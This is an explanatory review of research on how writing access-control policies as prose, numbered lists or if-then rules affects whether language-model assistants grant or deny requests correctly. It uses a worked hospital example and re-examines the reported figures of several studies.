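# How the format of access rules affects whether language models apply them correctly

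## What access rules are and the three ways of writing them

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may do what with which data. A hospital uses it to keep patient records from people who have no reason to read them, and a company uses it to hide salary data from most of its staff. Conventional software has made these decisions for decades. Organisations now also give sensitive data to AI assistants built on large language models, which are programs that generate text. An organisation can write its access rules in ordinary language, put them in the assistant's instructions and rely on the assistant to apply them.

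Access rules can take the form of a paragraph of prose, a numbered list of statements, or explicit conditions such as "if this, then permit". Each version can also include a sentence refusing everything else. A colleague comparing the versions would probably call them the same policy, but a language model may decide differently depending on which one it gets. The practical question is how often that happens and why. Few researchers have varied the format of access rules, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks.

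### The parts of a rule

An access rule is a statement of who may do what with which data, under which conditions. The policy is the whole set of access rules that applies to a system. A rule has five parts:

- The **subject** is the person or program making the request.
- The **action** is what the subject wants to do, such as read, edit or delete.
- The **resource** is the thing the subject wants to do it to, such as a file or a patient's record.
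- The **condition** is whatever else has to hold, for instance that it is during working hours.
- The **decision** is permit or deny.

The names vary slightly. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, uses "object" for the resource and "operation" for the action. The structure is stable, though, and software suppliers have built it into a common standard for asking and answering access questions. Under this standard, *Authorization API 1.0* (edited by Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a program sends a subject, an action, a resource and, optionally, context such as the time of day. The reply contains a decision that is either true or false. A chat assistant can also answer half of a question or ask one back, so whoever tests it has to decide how to score such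 replies.

In a simple example, a hospital has four roles: doctor, nurse, billing clerk and physiotherapist. It keeps three records on each patient: clinical notes, a medication list and invoices. The only action is reading, and the person asking either is or is not assigned to the patient, so there are 24 possible requests (4 × 3 × 2). The hospital wants to let assigned doctors read notes and medication lists, assigned nurses read medication lists, and billing clerks read any invoice.

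| Role | Clinical notes | Medication list | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | if assigned | if assigned | unmentioned |
| Nurse | unmentioned | if assigned | unmentioned |
| Billing clerk | unmentioned | unmentioned | always |
| Physiotherapist | unmentioned | unmentioned | unmentioned |

Each cell stands for two requests, one from an assigned person and one from an unassigned person. The three "if assigned" cells permit one request each and the "always" cell permits two, for a total of five. The policy doesn't cover the other 19. Some of those are easy to decide; for example, an unassigned physiotherapist has no obvious reason to ask for an invoice. But an assigned physiotherapist has a plausible reason to ask for the clinical notes, and the hospital may have forgotten to write that rule.

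The billing clerk's rule depends only on the job. This is role-based access control, in which an administrator attaches permissions to roles and then assigns people to roles. The doctor's rule also depends on a relation between this doctor and this patient. To express it with roles alone, the hospital would need a separate role for every patient, such as "doctor of patient 417". Hu and colleagues note that practitioners call this problem "role explosion". Attribute-based access control avoids it by letting a rule refer to any recorded characteristic of the person, the resource or the situation. In their example, nurse practitioners in a cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. A new nurse gets access as soon as someone records her post and department, without a change to the rule. Hu and colleagues treat the role as one more attribute, so one policy can easily combine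 both kinds of rule, as the hospital's does.

### One hospital policy in three formats

The three formats come from *I Apologize For Not Understanding Your Policy* (Mondragon, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with a smart-home policy in plain prose and formalised it in a simplified version of XACML, a standard language for access rules. From the XACML they derived a numbered list of short statements and a more compact set of if-then rules. They tested assistants on the prose, the list and the if-then rules, but not on the XACML.

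For the hospital, **informal text**, meaning a policy in ordinary prose, might look like this:

> Doctors can see the notes and medication of their patients. Nurses can also see the medication. Billing staff can open invoices.

An **enumerated list** is semi-formal. The statements have numbers or bullets but stay in ordinary language:

1. Doctors may read the clinical notes of patients assigned to them.
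2. Doctors may read the medication list of patients assigned to them.
3. Nurses may read the medication list of patients assigned to them.
4. Billing clerks may read the invoices of any patient.

**If-then rules** give each condition explicitly, together with an outcome:

1. If role = doctor and assigned = yes and record = clinical notes, then permit.
2. If role = doctor and assigned = yes and record = medication list, then permit.
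3. If role = nurse and assigned = yes and record = medication list, then permit.
4. If role = billing clerk and record = invoice, then permit.

Four rules are enough for five permitted requests because the last one has no condition on assignment and so covers two.

The informal text reads smoothly, and most people who know hospitals would take it the right way. But several of its phrases have a second reading:

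- **"Their patients"** can mean the patients assigned to the doctor who is asking, or the patients of the hospital's doctors in general. The broad reading gives unassigned doctors both notes and medication.
- **"Nurses can also see the medication"** leaves open whose medication. A reader may or may not carry "their patients" over from the sentence before. The word "also" is loose as well. It probably means nurses as well as doctors, but it could mean the medication as well as the notes, and then nurses get the clinical notes too.
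- **"Billing staff"** may mean the billing clerks, or anyone who works on bills, including a nurse who enters treatment codes.
- **"Can open invoices"** may cover every invoice. It may also, by analogy with the first sentence, cover only the patients whose accounts a clerk handles, and that reading takes away a request the hospital meant to permit.

Suppose a reader takes "billing staff" to mean the clerks and reads everything else as broadly as the grammar allows. Doctors and nurses then get access to notes and medication for every patient, and clerks get access to all invoices. This reading permits ten of the 24 requests, twice as many as the hospital intended.

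Mondragon and colleagues included a question of this type in their tests. Their health-record policy let only "Admin Staff" see personal data, and they asked the assistants whether nurses could see it. The answer depends on whether nurses count as administrative staff, which is unclear from the rule's wording.

People who translate policies into software have long known about this problem. Hu and colleagues warn that policies in natural language may be ambiguous and therefore hard to encode. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) cites earlier work that found inconsistent enforcement when people convert such documents by hand. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, though it studies translating access rules, not applying them. It compares rules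 that language models extracted from 714 sentences with the rules one human annotator had written for the same sentences. The two matched exactly for only 30–64% of sentences, yet the extracted rules were faithful to the sentence's meaning for 95.7% of all the sentences. So a single sentence often has more than one defensible formal version. The gap probably overstates the practical ambiguity, since two different formal versions can still give the same people access.

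Loose wording can also make a policy too broad. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) asked GPT-4 to write cloud-storage policies from general descriptions. They inspected the policies, found them too broad, and attributed this to the imprecise descriptions. The model was again writing rules rather than deciding requests, but the error resembles the broad reading of the hospital's prose.

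Prose can be as exact as a list. For example, "A doctor may read the clinical notes and the medication list of any patient assigned to that doctor" is as exact as the first two items of the hospital's list. That list differs from the hospital's informal text in both layout and explicitness. Layout is how a policy is set out when its content stays the same. Explicitness is how much of the intended policy is stated rather than left to inference. If a model does better with the list, a further experiment is needed to tell which of the two helped.

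### Computing a decision and predicting one

When a rule can be read in two ways, someone has to decide which reading applies. If conventional software enforces the policy, a person usually does this once, in advance, while translating the prose into formal rules. A policy engine, which is software that evaluates formal access rules, then always gives the same answer to the same request. In the architecture that Hu and colleagues describe, this part of the system "computes access decisions" and a second part enforces them.

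When an assigned nurse asks for a medication list, the engine looks up her role and assignment and goes through the if-then rules. Rules 1 and 2 do not apply because they require a doctor. Rule 3 requires a nurse, an assignment and a medication list. All three conditions hold, so the engine returns "permit". If an assigned physiotherapist asks for the notes, no rule matches, and the outcome depends on whether the policy has a default-deny clause, which refuses any request that no rule permits.

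With a language model, the operator instead puts the policy into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request. To write a reply, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the software picks one, and these steps repeat until the reply is complete. The model could hand over the medication list or decline, and the policy in the prompt changes how likely each reply is. This procedure doesn't force the model to check each rule in turn, although the model may well write out such a check before it answers.

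Format can matter because the numbering, the word order and words like "also" are all part of the input from which a model predicts. Compiling the rules for an engine removes their layout, so a numbered policy should let in the same people as the same policy in prose. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a model can answer the same question differently depending on phrasing or context, whereas traditional access rules are explicit and deterministic. The model also resolves ambiguities in the rules itself with each request, and may not resolve them the same way each time.

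A language model's predictions of access decisions can be right nearly every time. Zisad and Hasan (2026), in *LLMAC*, trained a fairly small model, Mistral 7B, on example decisions from a system for submitting and grading homework. It then decided 98.5% of test requests correctly, against 58.5% for a conventional attribute-based system. This comparison overstates the model's advantage. The researchers produced the correct answers by evaluating the policy in software, so an engine with the full policy and the same facts would have scored 100% by construction. Their attribute-based system got every grading request wrong, presumably because its rules did not include the condition that grading required at least two existing reviews. The model had also learnt the policy from training examples, so the result doesn't show how format affects a model that reads its rules in a system prompt.

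Some security specialists would not let a language model make these decisions. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of a list of risks from the software security non-profit OWASP, advises against delegating authorization checks to a model, through the system prompt or in any other way. The checks have to be deterministic and auditable, and OWASP considers language models unsuited to that for now. Delegation is also risky when the assistant already has the records in its input. With an engine, one component decides and another releases the data, but the assistant does both in the same reply, so there may be no later chance to catch a mistaken decision.

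### Wrong permits and wrong denials

An assistant makes a **wrong permit** when it grants a request the policy forbids, such as an unassigned doctor's request to read a patient's notes. It makes a **wrong denial** when it refuses a request the policy allows, such as an assigned nurse's request for the medication list. Klisura and colleagues call wrong permits "false permits" or "leakage", and discuss wrong denials as "over-refusal".

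The harm a wrong denial does depends on the setting. In the smart home that Mondragon and colleagues describe, a wrong denial is mostly an inconvenience, such as a homeowner being unable to turn on the lights, while a wrong permit can be dangerous because it may let a visitor work the front-door lock. In a hospital, a wrong denial can also be dangerous. The same researchers mention a surgeon who misses important information about a patient's allergy, which could happen if the surgeon is wrongly denied access to it.

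Both definitions assume that someone knows the right answer. For the hospital, the right answers come from the table of intended permissions and a default-deny clause, which together permit 5 requests and refuse 19. By that standard, an assistant that grants an unassigned nurse's request because of the loose second sentence has made a wrong permit, even though whoever wrote the prose is partly to blame. Klisura and colleagues got their right answers from a deterministic policy engine, but they acknowledge that real organisations' rules are often incomplete, overlapping or ambiguous. Anyone testing a model on such rules first has to decide what the organisation meant.

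The obvious way to score an assistant is accuracy, the share of requests it decides correctly. On this policy accuracy is a poor measure. An assistant that refuses everything, and is therefore of no use to anyone, gets all 19 forbidden requests right and scores 19 out of 24, or 79%. Here it is next to four other imaginary assistants:

| Behaviour | Correct (of 24) | Accuracy | Wrong permits (of 19) | Wrong denials (of 5) |
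|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 19 | 79% | 0 | 5 |
| Reads the informal text broadly | 19 | 79% | 5 | 0 |
| Ignores whether staff are assigned | 21 | 88% | 3 | 0 |
| Grants only assigned doctors' requests | 21 | 88% | 0 | 3 |
| Grants everything | 5 | 21% | 19 | 0 |

The first two have the same accuracy but no errors in common. One never releases anything, while the other gives access to everyone who should have it but also lets every doctor and nurse in the hospital see notes and medication. The next two differ in the same way, both at 88% accuracy. A hospital choosing between them would look at the last two columns and could mostly ignore accuracy.

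Reporting two rates solves this problem. The wrong-permit rate is the number of wrong permits divided by the number of requests the policy forbids (19 here). The wrong-denial rate is the number of wrong denials divided by the number of requests the policy allows (5 here). The assistant that refuses everything then has a wrong-permit rate of 0% and a wrong-denial rate of 100%, so readers can see that it performs badly.

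Researchers often use a different set of measures, borrowed from information retrieval. Refusal precision is the share of an assistant's refusals that were justified. Refusal recall is the share of forbidden requests that it refused, which equals one minus the wrong-permit rate. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Klisura and colleagues report all three for refusals, along with the leakage rate. These measures can also mislead. On this policy, refusal F1 ranks the assistant that refuses everything, which is useless, above the one that reads the prose broadly, which grants every legitimate request. The assistant that refuses everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 19/24, for an F1 of 0.88. The one that reads the prose broadly makes 14 refusals, all justified, but permits five forbidden requests. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 14/19, for an F1 of 0.85.

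These scores depend on which requests the tester includes. Counting each of the 24 combinations once makes forbidden requests the large majority, but in a working hospital most people probably ask for records they are entitled to see. If 90 of every 100 requests were legitimate, refusing everything would score 10%. Two studies with different mixes of requests can therefore report very different accuracies for assistants that behave identically. The two error rates do not depend on the balance of permitted and forbidden requests, though they still depend on how hard the requests within each group are.

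## Virtual assistants tested on policies from free text to if-then rules

The most direct evidence on format comes from Mondragon and colleagues, who used the same three formats as the hospital example. They tested four public assistants, ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek, on questions about access. They were interested in policies that ordinary people write for their own homes, cars or records, usually without a security specialist's help. Overall, the assistants did slightly better with an enumerated list than with informal text, and worst with if-then rules. But most of the differences are small, and the three versions of a policy did not always give the same people access.

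### Three policies and fifteen questions

The researchers wrote one policy for each of three settings. Every rule depends only on the requester's role:

- **Smart home:** homeowners and partners may use the lock, and everybody may use the television and the lights.
- **Smart car:** only drivers may give driving directions. Drivers and co-pilots may change the car's settings, and other passengers may change only the radio.
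- **Health records:** physicians, nurses and first responders may see medical data. Only administrative staff may see personally identifiable data.

Mondragon and colleagues call the free text "informal", the enumerated list "semi-formal" and the if-then rules "semi-formal-rule-based", although their charts label these rules "formal". In the smart home, the list has ten items, starting with "Homeowner can access Lock". The if-then version has five lines, such as "if role = partner, Lock Access = allowed".

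Each setting came with five yes-or-no questions. Most have a direct answer in the policy, such as whether visitors can watch television. A few require an inference, such as whether a homeowner can access a meter, which isn't in the smart-home policy. After the five answers, the researchers amended the policy in the same chat and repeated the questions. The smart-home amendment, for example, took access to the lock away from partners and gave it to visitors.

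They ran all of this with and without context. Without context, they pasted the policy into a fresh chat and asked questions about it. With context, they first had the assistant explain role-based access control and discuss the setting, then had it generate a policy from their instructions and asked about that policy. An assistant in the sessions with context could therefore make mistakes in restating the rules as well as in applying them. The sessions without context are closer to an assistant with a fixed policy in its system prompt, though here the policy arrived in a user's message.

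The researchers scored each answer against an expected answer and reported accuracy. Their sample results show two runs of each test. That makes 60 answers for each combination of assistant, format and context (five questions, three settings, two versions of the policy, before and after the amendment, and two runs), and the overall percentages all fit that total. Each answer therefore accounts for 1.7 percentage points.

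### Accuracy by assistant and format

| Assistant | Context | Informal text | Enumerated list | If-then rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | with | 93.3% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| ChatGPT | without | 93.3% | 95.0% | 91.7% |
| Gemini | with | 90.0% | 88.3% | 71.7% |
| Gemini | without | 91.7% | 95.0% | 95.0% (disputed below) |
| Copilot | with | 93.3% | 96.7% | 85.0% |
| Copilot | without | 91.7% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
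| DeepSeek | with | 95.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek | without | 90.0% | 91.7% | 93.3% |

The averages over the eight rows are 92.3% for informal text, 94.6% for the list and 89.2% for if-then rules. The order varies by assistant. Copilot did best with the list and worst with if-then rules, with or without context. DeepSeek had the same order with context, but without context it did best with if-then rules and worst with informal text. Gemini with context did best with informal text, by one answer, which contradicts the researchers' remark that every assistant did at least as well with the list as with informal text.

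The charts are also inconsistent with one another. The clearest case is Gemini's overall score of 95% for if-then rules without context. The chart that splits the results by setting shows 85%, 75% and 95% for the same combination, an average of 85%. The chart that splits them by stage shows 66.7% before the amendment and 90% after it, an average of 78.3%. An overall score can't be higher than both of its halves, so at least one chart is wrong. If the true figure is 85% or lower, if-then rules were Gemini's worst format in both kinds of session. Similarly, DeepSeek's overall score for if-then rules with context is 93.3%, but the chart by stage shows 76.7% before the amendment and 82% after it. ChatGPT's advantage for the list with context disappears in the chart by setting, where all three formats come to 93.3%.

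Even if the charts were perfect, the comparison between informal text and the list would be weak. The two differ by at most three answers out of 60 in any row, and a score of 56 out of 60 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84–97%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the answers as independent when the same few questions recur throughout.

The drop on if-then rules is harder to dismiss. With context, Gemini went from 54 correct answers on informal text to 43 on if-then rules, and Copilot went from 56 to 51. These two rows account for half of all the errors on if-then rules in the table. Mondragon and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less code-like text than ordinary prose in training, but they did not test this. ChatGPT and DeepSeek mostly handled the same rules well, so the format, if it is a problem, does not affect every assistant.

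### The versions did not always say the same thing

The policy versions differ in explicitness as well as layout, and in one setting they probably also differ in who gets access, so comparing them is not a fair test of format alone. They differ most visibly in how they treat requests that no rule mentions. The table below gives the number of errors for each setting and format, calculated from the per-setting chart by assuming 160 answers per cell. The chart doesn't fully match the overall scores, but the discrepancies change the counts by only a few errors and don't affect the pattern.

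| Setting | Informal text | Enumerated list | If-then rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home | 5 errors; denies everything else | 5 errors; denies everything else | 12 errors; denies everything else |
| Smart car | 19 errors; no default clause | 22 errors; allows everything else | 33 errors; allows by default |
| Health records | 13 errors; no default clause | 0 errors; denies everything else | 13 errors; denies by default |

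The list's overall advantage over informal text comes entirely from health records. The two formats tie in the smart home, where every version has a default-deny clause, and the list does slightly worse in the car.

The health-record list stated more than the prose did. It added a default-deny clause and seems to have included explicit refusals, since the later amendment removes a rule that first responders cannot access personal data. With the prose, an assistant had to infer that refusal from the word "only". The prose also uses "Admin Staff" where the questions use "Staff", and the if-then version removes this mismatch by using "Staff" in the rule. All four assistants answered every health-record question correctly when they had the list.

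The study can't show whether the default-deny clause reduced errors, because no condition adds or removes the clause while leaving the rest of the policy unchanged. The if-then version for health records also had the clause, and the assistants still made 13 errors with that version. Eleven of those came in sessions with context, where the assistant had to generate a policy first. Without context, the assistants made eight errors on the informal text, none on the list and two on the if-then rules. Stating more in the policy could explain this pattern, but so could the clearer role name.

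The smart car has the opposite problem. The prose version of its policy lets only drivers give directions, so a child may not. The structured versions forbid co-pilots and passengers from giving directions and allow everything else, so the assistant should refuse a child only if it counts children as passengers. The researchers then amended the policy to say that kids cannot give directions, which suggests that the original rules had not settled the question. They list the expected answers only for the smart home, so readers can't check which answer they counted as correct for the child.

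The rules about the radio are similarly unclear. The if-then rules deny passengers "Settings" but approve "Radio" by default, whereas the prose treats the radio as one of the settings. An assistant that applied the prose reading to the if-then rules would refuse a passenger the radio. Mondragon and colleagues attribute the low scores in the car to a shortage of public documentation about access control in cars, but the wording of the rules seems at least as likely a cause.

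Average accuracy rose for every assistant after the amendments, most of all for Gemini, from 81.7% to 91.1%. The researchers think longer sessions helped the assistants apply the rules, but in each setting the amendment directly answers two of the five questions. For example, an assistant that has just been told visitors can now use the lock can easily say whether they can use it. The assistants had also just answered the same questions.

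The amendments also weren't equivalent across formats. In the smart home, the list version has an instruction to remove the rule that lets partners use the lock. The if-then version has a new line denying partners the lock, with no mention of the old line that allows it. In the formal version behind these policies, the first matching rule applies. An assistant that put the new line at the end and followed that principle would wrongly still let partners in. It has to recognise that the new line replaces the old one.

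### A failure on a device the policy never mentions

The question about the meter shows how an assistant can go wrong even when the policy has a default-deny clause. The correct answer takes four steps:

1. The assistant looks for a rule about the meter and finds none.
2. It checks what the homeowner may use: the lock, the television and the lights.
3. It applies the final sentence of the policy, "Everything else is denied", to the meter.
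4. It refuses.

Some assistants left out the third step and wrongly answered that the homeowner could access the meter. The mistake is understandable, since the homeowner has every permission in the policy and real homeowners do read their own meters. Gemini sometimes replied that it could not determine the answer. This reply grants no access, but a policy with a default-deny clause does determine the answer. Gemini also tended to end its replies with a summary of the policy, and Mondragon and colleagues warn that repeating a misreading in a summary can hurt accuracy later in the session.

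These failures were occasional. In the sample results for the smart home, most answers about the meter were correct refusals under every format. Under the if-then rules, however, several answers wrongly refused visitors the television, and a few wrongly refused the homeowner the lights. None of the answers based on informal text or the list made either mistake. So some of the errors under the if-then rules in the smart home were inconvenient rather than dangerous. The researchers report only accuracy, which doesn't separate the two kinds of error, and the sample covers only one setting, so the split across the whole study is unknown.

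### The limits of testing consumer assistants

Testing a consumer assistant means testing a whole product. The company adds a system prompt that the tester can't see, and may also add filters, search and memory, or send requests to different models. Mondragon and colleagues cleared the assistant's memory after each session but couldn't control the other layers. They report that Copilot ran on GPT-4o, the same model as ChatGPT. Yet with context and if-then rules, Copilot made nine errors in 60 answers and ChatGPT made four. The difference could be due to chance or to what Microsoft and OpenAI each built around the model.

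Later research on other tasks gives an idea of how much these layers matter. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the ordinary chat website and the API, the connection that software developers use. Their nine benchmarks cover subjects such as reasoning, knowledge and social bias, not access rules. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points lower on the website, a larger difference than the average gap between informal text and the list in the access-rule study.

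Repeated runs also agreed less often on the website, 94.8% of the time compared with 96.9%. If the assistants in the access-rule study were about as consistent, about three of every 60 answers would change between runs, which is as large as the difference between informal text and the list in any row. Two runs are too few to average out this variation, and Wang and colleagues used five.

If using the website lowered accuracy equally for every format, the comparison of formats would still hold, because all three were tested through the same websites. However, the gap that Wang and colleagues found between the website and the API varied. It reached 28 points for one system on one benchmark, and on some others the website did better. Hidden instructions could likewise help with one format of access rules and hurt with another. When the researchers added publicly circulated versions of the hidden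 system prompts to their API requests, the answers became about as inconsistent as on the website, but the accuracy gap was almost unchanged. An organisation that reaches a model through the API and writes its own system prompt therefore can't assume that results from the public websites apply to it. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) draws a similar distinction for health research, describing the website and the API as different access systems and noting that researchers cannot fully reproduce the consumer version.

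Another difficulty is that Mondragon and colleagues held their sessions in September 2024 and March 2025 but give only one version for each assistant. The DeepSeek version dates from January 2025, so it can't have been tested in the first round. Companies can change an assistant considerably in six months. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to delusional and conspiratorial thinking, again a different task, and found that the same API model reversed its behaviour between tests two months apart.

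OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The later GPT-5.1 models left on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Nobody can now repeat the ChatGPT part of the study in the product that the researchers used. The accuracy figures describe outdated assistants, and newer ones may apply policies this short accurately in any format.

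### Later work on user-managed rules

Nobody appears to have repeated the format comparison with newer assistants. The most closely related later work either keeps the format fixed or addresses a different part of the problem.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants without a software background supervise a simulated AI agent, a program that acts on a user's behalf, for example by sending messages or spending money. Some participants set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. The share of the agent's unrequested actions that they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among participants who decided on each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then mostly approved the agent's requests. Yan fixed in advance which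 rule applied to which action, so no model could misread a rule. Even a model that applies users' rules perfectly may therefore give little protection if those rules leave the decision for later.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Say What You Mean*, tested six models on a much larger set of access rules, mainly for smart homes. Each of their 1,000 requests had a hand-labelled correct answer and came with the relevant policies in JSON, a structured data format with a labelled field for each part of a rule. They prompted the models to check the requester's identity and then go through each policy in turn. DeepSeek-V3 did best, deciding 88% of the requests correctly, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worst, at 59%. Because every policy was in JSON, we can't tell from these scores whether another format would have worked better.

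They do show that a structured layout does not guarantee good decisions. One possible reason is that the wording inside the structure can still be vague. For example, one policy lets family members adjust the air conditioning on the condition that "significant temperature changes require admin approval". The condition has its own labelled field, but the model still has to decide what counts as significant.

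## Experiments that separate the layout of a policy from its content

In the virtual assistant study, the versions of a policy often differed in content as well as layout, so the results can't show which of the two mattered. This confound is hard to avoid because anyone who rewrites prose as structured rules usually has to decide what the prose means.

Other researchers have come closer to separating layout from content, on tasks such as screening prompts and writing code. Changing the layout alone usually made little difference, while adding content sometimes made a large one. However, none of them tested access rules, and several of their comparisons separate layout from content less fully than they first appear to.

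### One phrase, two changes

The hospital's sentence "Nurses can also see the medication" doesn't specify whose medication it covers or what "also" adds. An author who rewrites it as an if-then rule has to decide both.

Nurses can make six of the 24 possible requests (three records, assigned or not), and the hospital wants to permit one of them. A model that doesn't infer from the sentence that the nurse must be assigned would permit two. If it also takes "also" to include the notes, it would permit four. The if-then rule permits one on any reasonable reading. A model may therefore do better with the rule only because it is less ambiguous, and a precise sentence might work just as well.

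Four versions of the rule separate the two changes:

| | Prose | If-then rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose** | Nurses can also see the medication. | If a nurse asks, then also permit the medication. |
| **Exact** | A nurse may read the medication list of any patient assigned to that nurse. | If role = nurse and assigned = yes and record = medication list, then permit. |

Moving across a row changes the layout, and moving down a column changes the explicitness. The loose if-then rule looks formal but still leaves open whose medication it covers. "Formalising" a policy normally means turning loose prose into exact if-then rules, which changes both layout and explicitness. A fair test of layout would stay within one row, and nobody appears to have published one for access rules.

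### The same content in another layout

Early results suggested that layout could matter a lot. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, describes two studies from 2024. Sclar et al. found that changing spacing, separators and capitalisation shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on some models. He et al. compared plain text, JSON and two other structured formats on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that no format was consistently best and that the more capable model was less sensitive to format. Those models are now several generations old, so these results are mostly of historical interest.

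Among the newer experiments on layout, *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) comes closest to an access decision. In it, a model follows a policy in its system prompt to check each prompt that a developer sends to an AI coding assistant. It blocks prompts that contain passwords, personal data or confidential business information, as well as attempts to manipulate the system. As with access rules, the model either allows or blocks a request, but its decision depends on what the text contains rather than on who is asking.

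Park and colleagues compared a policy in what they call natural language with the same policy in JSON. They used one 20-billion-parameter model and 927 synthetic prompts, of which 368 were sensitive and 559 harmless:

| | Natural language | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive prompts blocked | 96.5% | 92.7% |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Reported accuracy | 96.8% | 90.7% |
| Accuracy implied by the first two rows | 96.8% | 96.3% |

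The last row is a recalculation, and for JSON it doesn't match the reported figure. The JSON version missed about 27 sensitive prompts and wrongly blocked about seven harmless ones. That makes about 34 errors, but an accuracy of 90.7% would mean 86.

The way uncertain cases were scored could explain part of the gap. The model could answer "allow", "block" or "review", and the blocking rate counts "review" as blocked, but Park and colleagues don't say how accuracy counts it. If accuracy treats "review" as an error, the JSON version would need about 52 such answers, or 5.6% of all prompts, to explain the whole gap. But they report that fewer than 2% of answers were "review", which is at most 18 if that figure applies to the JSON version. Only the natural-language figures are consistent. When the model got only a one-line instruction, its two rates imply an accuracy of 83%, but the reported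 accuracy is 64.6%.

The main result depends on the doubtful number. Park and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the two formats, with a test statistic of 31.58, but if the formats produced 30 and 34 errors, that statistic could be at most 4. The two error rates are probably the better guide, and they show a trade-off. With JSON, the model let through about 14 more sensitive prompts and wrongly blocked about ten fewer harmless ones. In an access system, this would mean more wrong permits and fewer wrong denials.

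The comparison is also weak evidence about prose, because the "natural language" policy is a list under headings, with items such as "REVIEW when sensitivity depends on missing context". This is closer to an enumerated list than to informal text. The content may also have differed between the formats. One explanation Park and colleagues offer is that phrases in ordinary language convey intent more richly than a JSON rule, in which case the JSON version was missing some of the policy.

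Content mattered far more than layout, whatever the true effect of layout was. With the one-line instruction and no policy, the same model blocked only 60.1% of sensitive prompts. Removing just the definition of a manipulation attempt from the full policy lowered the blocking rate by 46.8 percentage points.

Pereira (2026), in *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, controlled the content more tightly. Pereira had GPT-5.4 solve 164 small programming problems while meeting a quality requirement, such as readable code or good error handling. Each requirement was written either as a paragraph or as JSON, and both versions came from the same record, which was based on an international quality standard. The share of problems solved differed by at most 1.3 percentage points between the two formats, and by at most 2.4 points on a stricter set of tests. None of these differences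 was statistically significant, and the largest favoured JSON.

This is good evidence that a capable model can understand the same requirements in either layout. However, the task is very different from an access decision. The requirement was added to a programming problem that the model could usually solve anyway, so misreading it would often not have changed the score.

Eliav tested more layouts, on five models. Each prompt asked for a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules, for example on its length, its first word, or words to include or avoid. The rules appeared as plain lines, as a list with headings and bullets in Markdown (a simple markup language), as flowing prose or as a table. A program checked whether the essay followed each rule. This tests whether a model can follow many rules about its own writing, which is different from deciding whether a nurse may see a record.

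No layout was best in every case. In 25 of the 30 comparisons between Markdown and plain lines, the share of rules followed differed by no more than 2.1 percentage points. Qwen 35B did better with plain lines at five of the six rule counts, by 4.8 points with 160 rules. The big exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose share with 40 rules was 18.1 points lower in prose than in plain lines. The other four models' shares differed by no more than a point. Many of Gemini's failed replies contained no essay, only the end of what looked like an internal check of the rules. An access assistant that failed this way would give no usable answer, which is a different problem from misreading the policy.

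The position of the rules mattered about as much as their layout. In Eliav's tests with 160 rules, putting them in the user's message instead of the system prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7 points. Mondragon and colleagues pasted their policies into the user's message, so their comparison may not hold for an assistant whose policy is in the system prompt.

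### How the number of rules affects compliance

Adding rules did much more damage in this experiment than changing their layout. The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule, averaged over layouts and positions:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 or 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
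| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Eliav's description of the rate as zero from 80 rules on is very nearly right. At 80 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote three perfect essays out of 160 and Qwen 27B wrote one. No model wrote any from 120 rules on.

Every rule applied to every essay, so a single error was enough to make an essay fail. If a model follows each of N rules with probability p, and its errors are independent, it follows all of them with probability p<sup>N</sup>. At p = 0.95, this is 60% for 10 rules but only 1.7% for 80. Usually only one or two access rules bear on a given request, so an assistant with 80 access rules won't necessarily fail every time. The chance of applying a single rule correctly is more relevant, though the model still has to find that rule among the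 others.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026) found a more gradual decline in tests with between one and 128 rules, which again were not access rules. In a statistical model fitted to the results, each doubling of the number of rules reduced the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about the same factor.

Suppose each doubling of the number of rules multiplied the odds of success by two-thirds, a figure invented for illustration. A model that succeeded 90% of the time with the hospital's four rules would have odds of 9 to 1. With eight rules the odds would be 6 to 1, or 86%, and with 64 rules about 1.8 to 1, or 64%. On this pattern, every added rule lowers the success rate, but the rate never drops suddenly.

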